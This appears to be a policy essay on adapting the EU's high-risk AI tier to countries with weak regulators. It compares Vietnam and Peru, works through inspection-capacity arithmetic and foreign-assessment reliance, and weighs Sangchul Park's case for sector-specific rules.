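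The duty to report incidents already applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours of an urgent incident, such as a death, or within five working days of other serious incidents. A follow-up is due within 15 days. These reports could become the first useful evidence on harm, if the ministry publishes them.

The fines are less clear because the law leaves administrative penalties to the government. In November the government issued Decree 401, which sets fines of up to 200 million dong (less than US$8,000) for organisations that break rules on the digital technology industry, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The decree takes effect on 22 December, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026).

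This decree may do little to enforce the AI law. LuatVietnam's *Digital technology violators might face fines of up to VND 200 million* describes what seems to be its draft, which dealt mostly with companies that falsify documents to get investment incentives, break the rules of technology zones or trade in banned second-hand equipment. The draft mentioned AI as one of the industries whose subsidies someone might claim fraudulently. If the final decree is similar, it protects the state's money more than people harmed by AI systems. Even if it covers high-risk duties, its maximum fine is well below South Korea's.

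The government has moved faster to regulate what people publish. Hạo Thiên reports in *Compared to the old regulations, how will the penalty level* that another 2026 decree, number 174, sharply increased fines for many online violations, including fake news. In May the public security ministry proposed further penalties for people who make or spread false content with AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026).

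The state could already punish critics without an AI law, though. In December 2025, before the law took effect, a court sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa in absentia to 17 years in prison for posts against the government, and the indictment cited deepfakes of party leaders. The new law mainly expands who could be liable. Le reports that an AI company could now share responsibility for such a deepfake if it hadn't labelled it properly. That gives AI companies a reason to block political content altogether, which would give the government more control without having to prosecute anyone.

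### Peru's tier without fines

Peru's AI law, Law 31814 of July 2023, is a short statute that promotes AI for economic and social development. It sets out principles, including risk-based safety standards, and makes the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, an office under the prime minister, the national authority on AI. The executive added the risk tiers by regulation in September 2025, more than two years later.

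That regulation is closer to the EU's Act than Vietnam's list is. It bans some uses, such as manipulating people's decisions, and requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, health care and access to social programmes. The applicant-ranking software is therefore high-risk in Peru. The duties take effect over several years, on different dates for different sectors, so there is no enforcement record to judge yet.

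CEPA reports that analysts think Peru "lacks the oversight muscle" to enforce its AI rules. It counts two AI laws and 17 bills, but it supports the claim with no figures on staff or budget and doesn't discuss what the secretariat can do. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*, a summary of an International Bar Association analysis, warns that EU-style duties on testing and documentation could strain regulators and small companies. That warning covers Latin America generally, so it isn't independent evidence about Peru.

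The legal texts are better evidence, and they mostly support the claim. Neither the statute nor the regulation, as issued, sets fines for breaching the high-risk duties. The executive couldn't have added them on its own, because under Peruvian administrative law only a statute can give an agency the power to punish, and Congress hadn't granted that power. A company that ignored the oversight duty would have broken the regulation but faced no fine under the AI rules.

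The secretariat is also an awkward choice to regulate companies. It mainly puts government services online and promotes digital technology. It is part of the prime minister's office, and few of Peru's recent prime ministers have lasted much more than a year, so it has little of the independence a regulator needs to pursue a long case.

At least two Peruvian authorities can act against companies. The data protection authority, part of the justice ministry, can fine a company up to roughly US$150,000 for misusing personal data, about 20 times Vietnam's new maximum. The consumer protection agency, Indecopi, can punish companies that mislead or discriminate against customers. A job applicant could complain if a company misused their data, but would have a much weaker case if a biased model rejected them using data the company had collected lawfully.

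### Whom the tier restrains

Some of Vietnam's high-risk list clearly does apply to the state. Seven of its 46 entries cover decisions that officials make in ethnic and religious affairs, which are sensitive subjects in a country that requires religious groups to register. An agency that let software decide on registrations, or withdraw benefits from people suspected of fraud, would have to meet the high-risk duties. Under the statute, agencies must also write and publish an impact assessment, leaving out secrets and personal data, for any high-risk system and for others that significantly affect human rights or social equality. These provisions show that the law isn't intended only to control companies.

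They still offer little protection. A listed use is legal once it has passed an impact assessment, even if the system classifies people by religion for administrative purposes. The agency writes that assessment itself, and no body outside the government is responsible for checking it. The EU, by comparison, bans software that infers someone's religion or race from biometric data such as photographs.

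The list also has no entry for policing, although, according to MediaLaws, Vietnamese judicial and prosecution bodies have used AI for tasks such as predicting where crime will occur. The law doesn't apply to AI used solely for defence or security. The EU Act similarly exempts AI used for national security and defence, but the Act does cover ordinary policing, and European police have to answer to courts that governments don't control.

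Vietnam's plans for its own administration make the condition about human review more important. The government's targets for 2030 are for data and AI to support 60% of administrative decisions and for every civil servant to use AI weekly, according to VNA's *Vietnam targets top-three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030*. If an official formally makes each decision, many of these systems will stay off the high-risk list, however closely officials follow their output. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which would have to object, is also responsible for carrying out this strategy and, according to its *Viet Nam to establish national AI development fund for 2026-2027 period* (2026), for the national AI fund.

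Officials also have discretion to reduce or waive a company's duties after a successful test in a regulatory sandbox. Depending on the case, a provincial government, a ministry or the public security ministry approves the test, an official explained in Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026). Lighter duties could help start-ups, and the official stressed that a test doesn't give a company the right to launch its product. But officials who can both suspend a system and waive its duties have considerable influence over the company that makes it.

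In most of the EU, a company or citizen could ask a court to control this discretion. Vietnamese courts can hear a challenge to an individual decision, such as a fine, but they can't strike down a decree or the prime minister's list, and they are not independent of the ruling Communist Party. In Peru, anyone can ask the courts to annul a regulation that conflicts with a statute or the constitution. Peru's rule that only statutes can create penalties also limited the executive, but the resulting tier barely restrains companies. The secretariat probably has more influence over ministries, whose digital work it already directs, than over private firms.

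Weak institutions can therefore affect a borrowed tier in different ways. Peru's executive can't punish companies under its AI rules, and the tier gives it very little new power. Vietnam's executive can write the list, suspend systems and set the penalties with almost no outside check, so the law as a whole extends officials' power more than it limits it. Most of this added power comes from the vague prohibitions and the power to suspend systems. By contrast, the high-risk list is fairly modest, and companies can read it.

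Kahn-Freund would have expected this, since the clauses about who decides changed most between the EU's law and Vietnam's. The portal may eventually provide evidence against that reading. If it publishes a penalty against a ministry or a provincial government once the deadlines have passed, that would show that the tier can restrain the state. A few years of penalties only against companies and people who post videos would suggest that it can't.

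## Choosing what to borrow when institutions differ

Peru has duties for high-risk AI systems but no fines for breaching them. Another legislature could avoid that gap by adding one clause, but it can't provide experienced inspectors that way. Before deciding which EU rules to copy, a legislature with a small regulator should therefore work out how many AI systems that regulator can examine.

### What 20 people can check

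Suppose the regulator has 20 technical staff who each work 220 days a year, and a full assessment of one high-risk system takes 40 staff-days. In that time, staff read the technical file, test the model and watch how people use it.

20 × 220 ÷ 40 = 110 assessments a year

These figures are invented, and 110 is optimistic because it leaves no time for training, writing guidance or defending decisions in court. If that work takes a quarter of everyone's time, the total falls to about 82.

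Suppose the country has 2,000 high-risk systems, of which 200 have a serious fault. The regulator receives 600 complaints a year and needs two days to sort each one, and 30% of the systems it then assesses are faulty.

| Approach | Work done in a year | Faulty systems found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every system | 110 of 2,000, so one round takes 18 years | About 11 | Models change long before their turn comes |
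| Check a random sample | 110 | About 11 | Most faulty systems escape |
| Act on complaints | 600 complaints sorted, 80 systems assessed | 24 | Misses systems that nobody knows about |

Checking every system within a year would take 364 staff and is the worst option for a small regulator, especially if companies must wait for approval before they can sell. Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, authorised 1,018 medical devices in its two highest risk classes in 2023, according to slides published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2024). Checking that many AI systems, at 40 staff-days each, would take 185 staff.

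Complaints find the most faults here, but only because of the 30% assumption. Unlike complaints, random checks let the regulator estimate how common faults are. If 11 of 110 randomly chosen systems are faulty, the rate for the whole country is probably between 6% and 17%. If the regulator reserved 30 assessments for random checks and used the rest on complaints, it would find about 18 faulty systems instead of 24, but it would learn a little about the systems that nobody complains about.

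### Which uses to cover, and who classifies them

A regulator that supervises the EU's whole list of high-risk uses needs people who understand hiring, credit, policing, education and border control. It could cover two or three uses with a much smaller team. Credit is the easiest place to start if the central bank already inspects lenders. Hiring may be more useful, because in many countries nobody inspects recruitment software. If complaints keep arriving about uses left off the shorter list, the legislature probably chose the wrong ones.

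If officials classified each system themselves, at two days per system, the 2,000 systems would occupy about 18 of the 20 staff for a year. Letting companies classify their own systems takes almost no staff time at first, but companies might quietly decide the law doesn't apply to them.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that only 18 of the 391 employers checked had posted an audit. The other 373 hadn't necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges whether its own tool does that. An outsider therefore can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

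A workable compromise is to let companies classify their own systems but require them to file a one-page record for every system used in a listed area, even those they consider exempt. One or two officials could then compare a register of these records with software vendors' customer lists, and a nearly empty register would be a clear sign that the arrangement was failing.

Companies may also lack the information to classify a system well. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares four African countries, notes that a bank can have mature internal controls and still know little about a vendor's model. A rule that requires companies to file should therefore also require vendors to tell their customers how the model works.

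### Relying on another country's assessment

If the regulator can't check every system before release, some will go unchecked unless someone else assesses them. Companies can assess their own systems, which requires no staff from the regulator until inspections begin. Private assessors can also do it, but they need training and supervision, and a small country may not have enough of them. A third option is to use assessments that another country has already made.

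In what medical device regulators call reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to a trusted foreign authority's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) distinguishes this shortened review from recognition, in which the regulator accepts the foreign decision with little or no review, and from work-sharing, in which several regulators do one job together.

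Brazil has used reliance for higher-risk devices since June 2024. Anvisa's *Normative Instruction* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Anvisa names the foreign authorities it trusts, which are those of Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States.
2. The manufacturer shows that one of them has approved an "essentially identical" device, with the same specifications, intended use, manufacturer and manufacturing process.
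3. It files that approval and the foreign instructions for use, along with the documents Brazil normally requires.
4. Anvisa can base its review partly or wholly on the foreign analysis. It can also switch to a full review, as long as it gives the manufacturer a reason.

Anvisa doesn't accept a foreign approval that itself relied on another regulator's review. Without this rule, several regulators could rely on one another while none of them examined the device.

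No EU body is on the list for these devices, although Anvisa's *Regulatory Reliance* names the European Medicines Agency among the authorities it relies on for medicines. Australia does accept certificates from the EU's notified bodies. According to the Australian regulator's guidance, *Use of market authorisation evidence from comparable overseas regulators for medical devices* (TGA, 2026), a detailed foreign audit report may let officials review a manufacturer's quality system without visiting the factory. But the regulator must still audit some kinds of application and can choose to audit any other.

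Relying on a foreign regulator's assessments is meant to free staff for work that no foreign authority can do. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) lists monitoring for harm, market surveillance and oversight of local manufacturers and distributors among these tasks.

For AI, certificate sharing is still mostly an idea. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes that countries recognise each other's AI certificates, but for most listed uses the EU will have no outside assessment to share. The IMDRF playbook describes a regulator in a similar position, whose foreign partner exempts low-risk devices from registration. The regulator relies on the partner only for the riskier devices that the partner assesses. By the same logic, an AI regulator shouldn't treat a CE marking on hiring software as a foreign approval.

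Even a thorough foreign assessment could miss local problems. Suppose a German assessor tests the ranking software on German applications and finds no bias against women. In Brazil, the software would process Portuguese CVs with unfamiliar universities and job titles, and many applicants would have done informal work of kinds it had never processed before. The German assessor would also have had no reason to compare results for Black and white Brazilians, or for applicants from different parts of Rio. Medical device regulators have a milder version of this problem, because bodies differ less between countries than job markets do. Reid (2025) explains in *MHRA Update* that Britain's regulator considered how similar foreign populations were to Britain's when it chose which regulatory systems to trust.

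The developer could retrain the software on Brazilian data, but then it would no longer be the product the German assessor examined. This is why AI fits the "essentially identical" test badly. A regulator could instead rely on the foreign assessment for security, logging and quality management, and run its own tests for accuracy and discrimination. If the local tests took 10 staff-days per system, 20 people could test 440 systems a year.

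Foreign enforcement may be even more useful than foreign approval. A legislature could require companies to report, within days, any foreign authority's order to correct or withdraw a system. One or two officials could handle these reports.

Reliance can fail without anyone noticing if officials count the wrong things. APACMed's *Reg Reliance Report 2026* (2026), from the medical technology industry's association in Asia, criticises "vanity metrics" such as the number of agreements signed. A better measure for AI would be the number of faults that local checks find in systems a foreign assessor has passed. If they never find any, either the foreign assessments are excellent or the local checks are too shallow.

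### Complaints and starting dates

A complaints office needs caseworkers who can demand documents and order a remedy, and only some of them need to understand machine learning. The legislature could create the office inside the AI regulator or give the work to an existing labour, consumer or data protection body. An existing body is usually cheaper and better known, but its staff may not recognise a complaint about software.

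New York City gave the job to its consumer and worker protection department. In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement of the hiring law "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one. Job applicants often don't know when AI is screening them, according to the comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. A system that depends on complaints therefore first needs a rule requiring employers to notify applicants, and inspectors to check that they do.

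That suggests starting with notice and registration, which need few staff and no technical standards. Complaints can follow once people are receiving notices, and testing duties can wait until the regulator has explained what a good test looks like. By then, the regulator could use the register and the complaints to see which uses cause trouble. Starting every duty at once is simpler for companies to plan for, but the regulator would need a full staff on the first day. South Korea took a third route, applying the duties while suspending the fines.

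Each stage should have a fixed date, and the legislature should fund the office and publish the forms before then. The schedule has failed if a duty begins before companies have a way to comply, as in Vietnam. Repeated postponement is another warning sign.

### Alternatives to a general tier

A legislature could also do without a general high-risk category. Britain leaves AI largely to existing sector regulators, while Japan and Singapore rely heavily on coordination and guidance for industry, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Sector regulators know their industries and can often use powers they already have. Brazil's Senate bill would combine sector regulators with a general high-risk category.

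Another option is to regulate the government's own software first. Ministries can write conditions into purchasing contracts and a national audit office can check compliance, so the country may not need a new regulator. The main weakness is that agencies may not disclose everything they use. A 2026 state audit questioned New York City's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). The city replied that its latest report listed a record number of tools, but that doesn't show whether the list was complete. This option also doesn't protect people whom private employers reject using AI.

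Rights to an explanation and an appeal, like those in Canada's Bill C-36, put most of the work on companies, but the state still needs a tribunal or regulator to settle the remaining disputes. These rights do little about bias that only shows up across many cases. If almost nobody uses the rights, or reviewers almost never change a decision, the rights probably aren't working.

Liability after harm requires the fewest inspectors but relies most heavily on courts. A rejected applicant's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and the company holds most of the evidence. Collective lawsuits help by sharing the cost among applicants, and a rule that makes the company disprove fault reduces the evidence they need. The EU hasn't solved this problem either. In 2022, the European Commission proposed easing the burden of proof in AI cases, but it dropped the proposal in 2025.

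### Park's case against general rules

In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues in detail for regulating AI by what it does. The European Commission justified a single package of duties by listing features that AI systems supposedly share, such as opacity and unpredictability. Park replies that these features are neither unique to AI nor common to all of it. Opacity matters to a loan applicant scored by a model, but much less to a passenger in a self-driving car, whose main concern is safety.

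If the harms differ, separate rules could prevent them at a lower cost than a single set of rules for all high-risk systems. Park also objects that general rules duplicate sector law and are too vague to follow, counting 230 uses of "appropriate" in the AI Act.

The alternative is a "contextual, coherent, and commensurable" framework. "Contextual" means separating the training of a model from its use, and then sorting uses by how they affect people. "Coherent" means giving each kind of use its own regulatory aims:

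| Kind of AI | Examples | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Self-driving cars, surgical robots | Safety |
| Allocative | Hiring, credit scoring | Fairness, explainability |
| Punitive | Criminal sentencing, fraud detection | Accuracy, explainability |
| Cognitive | Medical imaging, face recognition | Accuracy, robustness, privacy |
| Generative | Writing and image tools | Less infringement and misuse |

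"Commensurable" means using international standards to turn each aim into something measurable. The applicant-ranking software is allocative, so an inspector would test its fairness. Under the measure Park favours, equally qualified people should have an equal chance of passing, whatever their sex or race. If the software passes 160 of 200 qualified men and 120 of 200 qualified women, the gap is 20 percentage points. Deleting applicants' sex from the data may not close the gap. Amazon tried this with a recruiting model, which then marked down CVs that mentioned women's colleges.

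This would help a small regulator, whose inspectors could concentrate on two aims for hiring software instead of the EU's full set of duties. But a standard can't settle which groups to protect. Park accepts that this is a normative question, so each legislature would still have to answer it. Someone must also decide who counts as qualified and how large a gap is too large.

Parts of the case against the EU's approach are weaker. Park reports that the Commission estimated compliance costs at 30.5% of investment in high-risk AI, but that estimate dates from 2021, before lawmakers rewrote much of the proposal. A forecast that small firms' profits would fall by about 40% comes from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, a longstanding critic of such rules. And one of Park's examples of excessive regulation, a clothing retailer's customer-service chatbot, isn't high-risk under the final Act.

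Park is also sceptical of broad rights to an explanation, partly because applicants could use what they learn to game the model. This risk is a good reason not to publish a model's exact settings, but a weak one for refusing to tell an individual applicant that two late payments lowered their score.

### When sector rules leave gaps

Park concedes that general rules avoid "regulatory vacuums", and for a country with few strong regulators this may be the deciding point. If only the central bank is capable, sector rules would protect borrowers but do little for job applicants, students and tenants. Writing five good sets of rules would also take five teams who understand both AI and their sector, all recruiting from the same small pool of experts.

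*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such gaps. It found that duties to report incidents mostly came from older regulatory regimes and covered only what those regimes already covered. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. The study covers general-purpose models, so it is only indirect evidence about hiring or credit, but a sector regulator's old powers could easily fail to cover new software in the same way.

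A general law could require much less than the EU's and still fill most of these gaps. It would need a duty to tell people about the AI, a register, a place to complain, and a power to demand documents and order corrections. Sector regulators could add tests like Park's where they had the staff to run them. The supermarket's applicants would get less protection than the AI Act requires, but 20 people could plausibly enforce this simpler law.
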